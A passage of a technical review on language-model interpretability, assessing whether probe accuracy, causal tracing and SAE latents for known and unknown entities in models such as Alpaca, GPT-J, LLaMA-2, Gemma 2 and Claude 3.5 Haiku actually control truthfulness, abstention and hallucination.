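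Their own intervention multiplies each head's output by a gate that increases with the head's probe accuracy. It improved agreement with the supplied context on several benchmarks, and probe accuracy scores from the base model worked about as well as scores computed separately for the models derived from it. This extends the evidence for control to newer models but doesn't settle whether the heads with accurate probes are special.

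### Optimized edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made the missing comparison with random heads. Using Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, they selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and drew 16 random sets of 16 heads. With the original type of edit, editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which often had no noticeable effect.

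The comparison is biased against the random heads, which weakens it as evidence for localization. The shift for each head comes from the same activations that determine its probe accuracy. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, the estimated direction is mostly noise. The edit may then fail because the direction is bad, even if a different vector at the same head would work.

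Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They paired a true answer $y^+$ with a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$ and minimized

$$\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+\mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_\phi(y_i^-\mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the unedited model's probabilities and $\pi_\phi$ the edited model's. Training makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one, compared with the unedited model, until the logarithm reaches a target set by $\tau$. The target discourages changes larger than the task needs.

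The edit to each layer adds

$$\langle a, o\rangle \sum_{i \in S} W_i b_i$$

to the residual stream. Here, $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $S$ is the set of heads chosen for editing, and $W_i$ is the matrix through which head $i$ writes. Training finds the vectors $b_i$, which play the part of the steering directions, and $a$, which sets the strength for each input. The original method instead uses a fixed strength.

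With these optimized edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as the same training applied to all heads in every layer. But the same random sets that had failed before often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then optimized edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five matched the training on all heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the 24 were representative, roughly 200 of Alpaca's 1,024 heads would match it on their own, although with a sample this small the true number could be below 100 or above 400.

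This can happen because all heads write to the same residual stream. Training can use almost any head to add a vector that later layers turn into a more truthful answer, even if the head carried no information about truth before the edit.

A defender of localization could reply that the selected heads may still be the ones that normally carry information about truth. An optimized edit measures what researchers can make a head do, while localization may concern what the head does in an unedited model. To test this, researchers would need to remove or swap the heads' natural outputs and compare the effect with that of the same edit at random heads.

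Two further points favour the defender. First, as Wang and Veitch describe the method, only the vectors $b_i$ are restricted to the chosen heads. The strength $\langle a, o\rangle$ can depend on every head in the layer, so an edit at a random head might use information from a truthful head beside it. Second, the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple choice. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it writes, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of localization either.

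The localization claim could still be true given these replies, but they provide no evidence for it. The original argument was that the heads must be special because editing them worked, which doesn't follow if editing random heads works too. And if changes in many unrelated heads can alter how truthful a model is, a detector that monitors only the 16 heads with the best probes could miss such changes. The experiment covers just one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark, but a single clear counterexample is enough to show that successful editing doesn't establish localization.

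### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

The failure may not be specific to probes, which only measure association. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mismatch when the localization came from an intervention. It tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 652 facts that the model could complete correctly.

Hase and colleagues' main localization method was causal tracing. For a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, a model might give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token position in a few adjacent layers, leaving the noise in place. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns. Hase and colleagues restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers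 and took the largest effect across token positions.

They then tried to overwrite each fact at different layers. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix so that the model completes the prompt with a chosen falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The rewrite score is the increase in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, editing layers with larger tracing effects should give higher rewrite scores.

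Larger tracing effects did not go with higher rewrite scores. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relation was most clearly positive when they trained the model to recover the correct fact from a noised subject, which is almost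 the same task as causal tracing, and even then tracing added about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues don't reject tracing, but they think it answers a different question, which is where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt. An edit elsewhere may override that information. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This strengthens the defender's reply to Wang and Veitch, because a component can carry information in ordinary use without being the best place to edit. A successful edit therefore can't confirm where the information was. GPT-J and the short factual prompts are a narrow test, and Hase and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently.

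### Equally accurate probes can have very different effects

Even at a fixed location, a probe's accuracy does little to predict the effect of editing along its direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) showed this using simple statements whose truth the models were very likely to recognize. The paper tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the largest of which is well above the size used in most of these experiments.

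Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find which layers and token positions affect the model's label. The prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and token position at a time, and measured the change in $\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$.

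Copying activations had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the final position of the prompt. The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those at the final position already encode the label. Marks and Tegmark therefore looked for a representation of truth in the activations over the statement's last word and full stop. Patching had shown that something in these activations affects the verdict, but not that it represents truth.

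They next computed directions from those activations, using logistic regression and differences of means, among other methods. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would make the average false statement look like the average true one. Then they tested the edits on statements about a different topic, the English meanings of Spanish words. They report each effect as a fraction of the normal difference in $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ between true and false statements. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

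| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
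| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on city statements had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means had about six times the effect of logistic regression at making the model treat false statements as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two had nearly equal effects. Li and colleagues had found a smaller advantage for the difference of means in LLaMA-7B, where it raised the main TruthfulQA score to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's own direction.

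An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose truth adds $(1, 0)$ to an activation and falsehood adds $(-1, 0)$, while an unrelated feature adds varying amounts of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$. A probe along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the unrelated feature, is unaffected by that feature and classifies every statement correctly. Marks and Tegmark's rule scales the edit along this direction to $(1.28, -0.96)$. A later component that responds only to the first coordinate receives a change of 1.28 from the probe's edit and 2 from the difference of means, although each edit shifts its own probe's output by the full average difference between false and true statements.

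The example also shows a weakness in the comparison. Under this scaling rule, the difference-of-means edit is never shorter than the logistic regression edit, so part of its advantage may come from size. The difference-of-means edit also shifts everything that differs on average between the true and false training statements, whether or not it represents truth. Because Marks and Tegmark added the direction to every activation in the end-of-statement group, the shifts can accumulate across layers. Their edits are much closer to natural values than a shift of 15 standard deviations, but they aren't exact interchanges.

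Marks and Tegmark built the directions in the last two rows of the table from text with no factual claims, by comparing passages that ended in the most likely token with passages that ended in the 100th most likely. The resulting probes classified truth poorly, and did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Still, the difference-of-means direction had an effect of 0.70 at shifting the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts from false to true, close to the 0.77 for the direction built from city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements. An edit can therefore change verdicts about truth even if its direction represents how probable the text is.

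Huang reasonably regards these interventions as more specific evidence of causal use than classification accuracy. But they change the label a model gives to a statement in its prompt, not a false answer that it produces itself. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief because their statements are uncontroversial. The two often differ on TruthfulQA questions, so a direction that tracks common belief could pass the test on cities and Spanish words but still favour the wrong answers on TruthfulQA.

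## Latents that recognise known and unknown entities

The truth directions in the last section changed a model's verdict on statements it had not written. Two SAE latents in Gemma 2 are more closely connected to hallucination, because steering with them changes whether the model abstains or invents an answer about an unfamiliar name. Ferrando and colleagues, who found the latents, argued that they are crucial to abstention. Che and Li later set the same latents to natural values, and abstention barely changed.

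### Finding latents that work across entity types

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts. They had the base version of Gemma 2, which has had no chat training, complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They discarded entities for which the model got exactly one attribute right, which fell between the known and unknown labels described earlier. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong. A model may guess a city's country from its name, or have learned a lot about a film but not the attributes that Wikidata lists.

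They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and passed it through a public set of SAEs, one for each layer. For each latent $j$ and entity type $t$, they calculated the share of known and of unknown prompts on which the latent was active. The separation score for unknown entities is the difference between the two shares:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}.$$

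The score for known entities has the opposite sign. A latent could score well on players just by responding to rare surnames, so Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types. For example, they would choose a latent that scores 0.5 on all four types over one that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, even though the latter has a higher average. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

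In Gemma 2 2B, this search found a known-entity latent at layer 13 and an unknown-entity latent at layer 15. The unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, it was active 53% of the time, compared with 6% for the known-entity latent.

Ferrando and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation, that the latents track how predictable a name's tokens are. Famous names appear more often in training text, so their tokens should be easier to predict. The researchers correlated each latent's activation on web text with the probability the model had given to the token, and found correlations between 0 and 0.067 across three models.

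This test is weaker than it looks because the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, so its correlation with token probability would be small even if the two were closely related. If we treat the latent as either on or off, and suppose that tokens are one standard deviation more predictable when it is on, the correlation would be only about 0.08. The measured correlation was 0.067. The result is more reassuring for the unknown-entity latent in the same model, whose correlation was zero.

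### Steering and orthogonalization

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base model but tested their effect on abstention in the chat version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the fixed tokens that end the user's turn. The coefficient was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

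Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B abstain on nearly every question. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced abstention only slightly overall, although it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity latent didn't reduce abstention at all.

The effect of the coefficient on a single question can be erratic. Without the edit, Gemma's output gave Berlin as the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst. At a coefficient of 200 the output was a refusal, but at 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player. At 700 the output was a request for the correct spelling of his name.

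Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model. Their method, weight orthogonalization, edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^\top d,$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction, as a row vector of length one. The subtracted term is the part of each output that lies along $d$, so no component can write in that direction at any layer or token. Abstention fell by a large amount.

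This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction, because it removes something the model normally has. But it sets the component along $d$ to zero everywhere, which may be an unnatural value, and also removes part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with $d$. The comparison with random latents covered only steering, so we don't know how much removing an arbitrary direction would reduce abstention.

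### Attention to the entity's name

Ferrando and colleagues proposed that the latents might affect answers through the later attention heads that extract attributes from a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, for example, head 5 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors". This head and others like it attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones.

The latents are in the residual stream at the name, from which these heads compute their keys. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the name, even when the entity was known, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. Ferrando and colleagues compared these effects with those of ten random latents. The top known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than the random latent in all ten comparisons in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in seven of ten in Llama. The top unknown-entity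 latent lowered attention significantly more than the random latent in nine comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but in only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B lowered it significantly more in nine.

These comparisons used a coefficient of 100 in Gemma, much smaller than in the abstention experiment. Che and Li's measurements in the chat model imply that this would raise the unknown-entity latent by about 28 units. Its highest unedited value on their 400 questions was 31.7, so the edit may stay near the top of the natural range. The effect on attention is therefore less open to the objection that the edit was unnaturally large. But this doesn't show that reduced attention makes the model abstain, because a model that extracts fewer attributes still has to choose between guessing and declining.

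The latents also affected the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B was more likely to answer "Yes" than "No", even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent moved its answers about known entities toward "No", and steering with the known-entity latent moved its answers about unknown entities slightly further toward "Yes".

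### A different latent for wrong answers

A model can recognise an entity but lack a particular fact about it, so it can fail on questions about familiar names too. Ferrando and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers, excluding abstentions, from the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2. They read the residual stream just before the answer began, and left out basketball players because the model declined to answer almost every question about them.

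For each latent, they divided the difference between its average activation on correct and wrong answers by the standard error of that difference. They again ranked latents by their weakest result across entity types. The top latent had the AUROC of 0.732 mentioned earlier. In ordinary text, it activates on statements such as one that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", which suggests it represents something undisclosed or unknown.

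Ferrando and colleagues report no intervention on this latent, so the evidence shows only that it is associated with errors. The steering results are for the entity latents, which come from a different model and predict something different. Those results therefore don't show that this latent controls the errors it predicts.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation in a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. The paper's probes originally treated wrong answers and refusals as one class, although Llama refused 62.9% of questions on one benchmark. With refusals removed, a probe could still distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A probe for refusal alone beat the best prompt-based baseline by 18 percentage points on one benchmark and 25 on another. The paper concludes that a refusal signal could explain the original result in Qwen3. But Qwen3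 refused only 1.7% of questions on the first benchmark, which left little data to test this.

### Abstention as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Anthropic's researchers broke the model's activations into features with a learned dictionary similar to an SAE, then traced which features promoted or inhibited others on a few prompts. They compared a question about the sport that Michael Jordan plays with the same question about Michael Batkin, whom the model doesn't know. Their account has three parts:

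1. Features that are active in any chat between a user and the assistant activate "can't answer" features, so the model is inclined to abstain by default.
2. Generic name features activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen this inclination.
3. Features for a famous person activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features and allow the model to respond.

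On this account, Claude declines to answer the Batkin question because nothing inhibits its default of declining. The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, and Claude then said that he plays chess. Inhibiting the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features could also make it invent a sport. Conversely, inhibiting the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes made Claude reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

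Contrary to one prediction, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude abstain about Jordan. The researchers also had to intervene at strengths that were high relative to the features' activations on the original prompts, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. As with Gemma, most of these interventions are evidence that the features can control whether the model answers.

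On this account, hallucination can occur when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. The "known entity" features may still switch off the default, and the model then produces a plausible answer. Anthropic calls this a "misfire". For example, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the features that had been active for Jordan were also active here, though more weakly. When the researchers inhibited them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually abstained.

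This experiment directly tests whether such a feature causes hallucination, because the model made the error without any editing and lowering the feature prevented it. The result fits the first of the four arrangements described earlier, in which a familiarity feature makes the model answer when it would otherwise decline. But the experiment used only one prompt and inhibited the feature substantially, so a smaller, more natural change might not have prevented the error.

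A detector that flags only unknown names would probably miss Claude's error about Karpathy, because Claude recognised his name. Anthropic's summary says that misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Claude did know something about Karpathy, though, because its wrong answer came from the right field.

### Setting the latent to a natural value

Che and Li tested the two published latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first confirmed the association on 800 entities that Ferrando and colleagues had held out. The known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent with an AUROC of 0.745. These values measure recognition of entities, so they aren't comparable with the 0.732 for predicting errors.

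Che and Li then repeated the steering experiment with a coefficient of 400 on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention rose from 33.0% to 79.0%, with similar increases for players, films, cities and songs. They used a language model to classify whole responses, and counted a response as an answer if it supplied one, even with a disclaimer. On 574 responses that two people had also labelled, the classifier's balanced accuracy for abstention was 0.94. Ferrando and colleagues had counted abstentions by searching for standard phrases, which would have given a steered rate of 92.3%. Steering therefore does increase abstention, but the original scoring rule made the effect look somewhat stronger.

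Che and Li then set the unknown-entity latent to fixed values at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions about unknown entities:

| Unknown-entity latent | Typical value | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8 | 37.0% |
| High natural value | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Extreme value, as reached by steering | 117 | 49.0% |

The high natural value was near the 95th percentile of unedited activations in a development set. Setting the latent to this value raised abstention by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, while the extreme value raised it by 12.0. The natural edit raised the latent by about 11 units from its median, more than twice the average difference of 4.6 between matched known and unknown entities.

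A small, steady effect of the latent at all values could explain the three abstention rates. The extreme edit raised the latent by about 112 units and abstention by 12 points, or roughly 0.11 points per unit. At that rate, the natural edit would add 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 that Che and Li observed. Steering would then work because it moves the latent so far. The extreme edit may instead have acted through later components that natural variation never affects, as Che and Li suggest. Under either explanation, the latent's ordinary variation at this token makes little difference to abstention.

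The number of edited tokens matters as well as the size of the edit. The published steering added the direction at every token from the name to the end of the prompt and raised abstention by 46 points. Setting the latent to about the same extreme value at the name alone raised it by 12 points. Much of the published effect therefore depends on edits at later tokens, which weren't used to select the latents. Che and Li didn't test natural values across all of those tokens, so the gap between 46 points and 1.5 reflects differences in both the size of the edit and the number of tokens edited.

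The latents can still be useful tools. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses latents of this kind as core components in a method for making models forget. Such a method may only require that the latents can be used to control the model's behaviour.

### Swapping values between known and unknown entities

Raising a latent on questions about unknown entities can't show how much of the difference between known and unknown entities the latent accounts for. To measure this, Che and Li ran installation and removal on 148 matched pairs of questions. Gemma abstained on 30.4% of the questions about known entities and 58.1% of those about unknown ones, a natural contrast of 27.7 points.

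They also tested what they call dense directions, which are their difference-of-means directions for known and unknown entities. The table gives the three fractions defined earlier, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma unknown-entity latent | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not run |
| Gemma known-entity latent | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not run |
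| Gemma dense direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Llama dense direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

All four intervals for the latents include zero, and their upper ends are fairly high because 148 pairs is a small sample. The data rule out either latent accounting for most of the contrast at this token, but one of them could still account for a quarter of it. The evidence is stronger for the known-entity latent, since setting it to the value it takes on known entities cut abstention by 5.4 points on questions about unknown entities.

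Removing the dense direction cut Gemma's abstention on unknown entities by 16.9 points, a larger effect than the latents had on the same 148 pairs. So Gemma seems to use information at the name that differs between known and unknown entities, and the two latents capture only part of it. That information may not be familiarity, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern on 400 pairs. It abstained on 30.0% of known entities and 74.8% of unknown ones. Installing the unknown value raised abstention on known entities to 70.0%, close to the rate for unknown entities. But removing that value from questions about unknown entities lowered abstention only to 71.8%. The estimated effect of the direction on abstention in Llama therefore depends heavily on which test a researcher runs.

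The simple circuits described earlier partly fit these results. Gemma's weak installation, stronger removal and weak rescue resemble an AND circuit, where abstention requires both the direction and other conditions. Llama's strong installation and weak removal resemble an OR circuit, where either the direction or other components can produce abstention. But an OR circuit should also give strong rescue, and restoring the direction in Llama reversed only about a quarter of the upstream edit's effect. The upstream edit cut abstention by just 12.5 points. It probably left other routes to abstention intact, and most of its effect didn't pass through the restored direction.

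Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for the edits, which could also explain the weak removal in Llama and the weak rescue in both models. If so, these fractions understate the directions' normal role.

### One entity under two names

Che and Li asked about the same entity under a common name and a rare alias, which removed some of the other differences between known and unknown entities. For example, they asked for the genre of a video game, calling it "Battlefield Play4Free" in one question and "BFP4F" in the other. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the activation of the known-entity latent.

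Copying the latent's value from the common-name question into the rare-name question changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6), but it should have improved accuracy if the latent were responsible for the gain. Copying the whole residual stream vector at the same layer and token raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full gain. The useful information was therefore present at that position, but not in the latent.

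This result is more precise than the one for abstention, since the interval puts the latent's share of the gain at about a seventh at most. It also tests the proposed attention mechanism. If the latent's natural variation made later heads extract more attributes, we would expect at least some improvement in accuracy. One could object that the latent's role is to let the model answer, not to supply the game's genre. That objection is fair for abstention but less convincing as a defence of the attention mechanism.

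The whole residual stream vector may help because it identifies the particular entity. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for single neurons tied to individual entities in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The same neuron ranked first for an acronym and its full form, and "Paris" also kept the same top-ranked neuron when written in several scripts. Suppressing a neuron tied to London in Qwen3-8B affected London more than Paris, though this causal evidence was weaker than the evidence from Qwen2.5. Such a neuron could connect an alias like "BFP4F" to stored facts about the game, which a general familiarity signal could not do because it doesn't identify which game the alias refers to.

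### Whether the tests could have found a larger effect

To check whether their methods could produce large effects at all, Che and Li fitted a refusal direction in the same Gemma model, using prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or refuse. At one layer and the final token of the prompt, they set the activation along this direction to its average value for refusal prompts, which raised refusals by 29 points. So an edit of natural size at a single token can substantially change what Gemma does. The comparison with the small effects isn't exact, because this edit was at a later token and affected refusal on instruction, not abstention from lack of knowledge.

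The second control was the group of grammar features mentioned earlier, which help Pythia-70M, a very small open model, choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". Installation reproduced 0.95 of the natural contrast, removal eliminated 0.95 and rescue reversed 0.88. All three tests can therefore give high results, but this problem was much easier than testing a single latent for entity recognition. The paired sentences differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and Che and Li edited 147 features across six layers.

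The grammar features also show that results depend on how a researcher sets a feature's value. Che and Li's main method added each feature's own direction. Another method searched for a change to the residual stream that would give exactly the requested SAE feature values. It matched those values far more closely, yet installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE's output, so matching the feature values more closely doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to its normal computation.

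### What a test at one token can miss

Results for the refusal direction give a reason not to dismiss the entity latents. Che and Li found that ablating this direction at one layer and token reduced refusals by only 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token reduced them by 45. A direction can therefore look minor when tested at a single location even if removing it everywhere has a large effect.

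The same could be true of the unknown-entity latent. Its removal fraction of 0.07 was measured at one layer and one token, while Ferrando and colleagues' orthogonalization removed its direction from the whole model and greatly reduced abstention. Che and Li didn't repeat that experiment. The two results are compatible if the model writes similar information at many places, or if orthogonalization damages other features that abstention depends on. Removing random directions from the whole model, or swapping natural values at every token from the name onward, would help decide between these explanations.

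The audit also leaves open whether a group of latents could do what neither does alone. This is plausible because removing the dense direction had a larger effect. Gemma may spread the relevant information over many latents, and the selection rule picked only the best one for known entities and the best one for unknown entities. The results also don't settle what happens in larger models, since the audit's two entity models have 2 and 8 billion parameters. Che and Li cite a replication in Qwen by Vicentino (2026), who found that steering single features did not improve calibration.

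Che and Li ran no rescue test for either latent, so the removal fractions are only lower bounds on the latents' use strengths. If the latents belong to an OR circuit, removing them would miss their role, but a rescue test could reveal it.

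## Why a near-perfect detector can fail as a control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that one direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B separated invented entities from real ones without error, yet adding it to the residual stream made the model fabricate more. This result counts against the idea that a more accurate detector makes a better control. That idea might have explained why the entity latents in Gemma 2, which were imperfect detectors of what the model knows, had only a small effect on abstention.

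### Invented names and real ones

The detection test used 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. Galeone and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and tested it on one held-out question at a time. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 from layer 5 onward in the 26-layer model. A single attention head in layer 9 did equally well, and one SAE latent was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones.

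They then tried to use these signals as controls. Amplifying the SAE latent up to 50 times didn't change how often Gemma abstained, and neither did ablating the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the two groups. The difference-of-means direction also had an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it reduced abstention.

This may be because the difference of means compares two kinds of question, not two kinds of response, and Gemma fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Shifting the residual stream toward its average for those questions may therefore move the model toward a state in which it usually fabricates. A direction from the invented-entity questions that Gemma answered to those it declined might work better, but Galeone and colleagues don't report one. The paper's title also overstates the failure, because a direction that increases fabrication does affect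 the behaviour.

The perfect AUROC is less impressive because many of the fake names look invented. The norm of the name's input embedding, computed before any layer runs, separated the groups with 83% accuracy. Galeone and colleagues reply that the layer 9 head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names probably contain rarer tokens too. Even the fakes whose names supposedly carry no clue include "Treaty of Valmora", which looks invented. An invented person with an ordinary name, such as Wilson Brown, would be a harder test. If the probe mostly detects how unusual a name looks, it is not surprising that its direction fails to produce abstention.

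Galeone and colleagues conclude instead that a tendency to copy the name outweighs the detection signal. When they applied the output matrix to the residual stream at layer 25, the top token for the Norlandia question was "Nor", with a probability of about 99%. Removing the activation's component along the detection direction barely changed this result. But they also found that copying is even more dominant for real entities, and Gemma usually answers questions about those correctly, so copying alone can't explain why the model fabricates.

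### Cosine in 2,304 dimensions

Galeone and colleagues also built two directions from Gemma's output matrix to compare detection with control. Each token has a row in this matrix, and adding that row to the final residual stream raises the token's logit. For the hand-picked detection direction, they averaged the rows for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", then subtracted the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". Their "refusal direction" contrasts "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" with "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

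They measured how closely two directions $d$ and $e$ align by their cosine,

$$\cos(d, e) = \frac{d^\top e}{\lVert d \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, because the products of their coordinates mostly cancel. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine of two random directions averages zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02.

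The cosine between the hand-picked detection direction and the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. This is six times the chance level, but the two directions are far from aligned. The cosine between the difference of means and the refusal direction was −0.06. Galeone and colleagues treat this as essentially chance, although it is nearly three standard deviations below zero. Real activations don't point in all directions equally, so the chance level for random vectors is probably too low.

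The value of 0.12 may mostly reflect the choice of words. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. If the tokens' rows were perpendicular and equally long, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\,(1 + 1 - 1)}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 0.11.$$

Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models from three families (1 to 9 billion parameters), and argue that the agreement can't be an artifact of token selection. But they used the same word lists for every model, so the overlap would push all the cosines toward a similar value. They also found that Gemma's cosine was almost the same before and after chat training (0.1197 and 0.1200), and concluded that the geometry comes from pretraining. Because both directions come from the output matrix, this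 mainly shows that chat training hardly changed that matrix. The −0.06 is better evidence of a gap, since the difference of means uses no chosen tokens.

### One direction that detects and controls an output format

By contrast, a direction that detected Gemma's output format could also change it. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, Gemma always put three backticks before it, as programmers do to mark code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output row for the backticks from the row for an opening brace, the first character of JSON without backticks. The resulting direction separated the two formats, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the backticks from every answer to 32 simple arithmetic questions while leaving the answers correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

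Galeone and colleagues reject the idea that a high cosine between the detecting and controlling directions predicts successful steering, partly because the cosine of 1 for output format comes from using the same vector in both roles. A difference-of-means direction for format was nearly perpendicular to the one that steered, just as it was for hallucination. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the values that Llama-3.1-8B emphasizes in its answers. Cosines between probe directions and steering directions were all between 0.01 and 0.09, no higher than chance, although the steering directions had measurable effects.

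There is also no single detection direction to compare with the control. The hand-picked and difference-of-means directions both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. If two groups of activations are far apart, many different directions can separate them, and most may be unrelated to the output.

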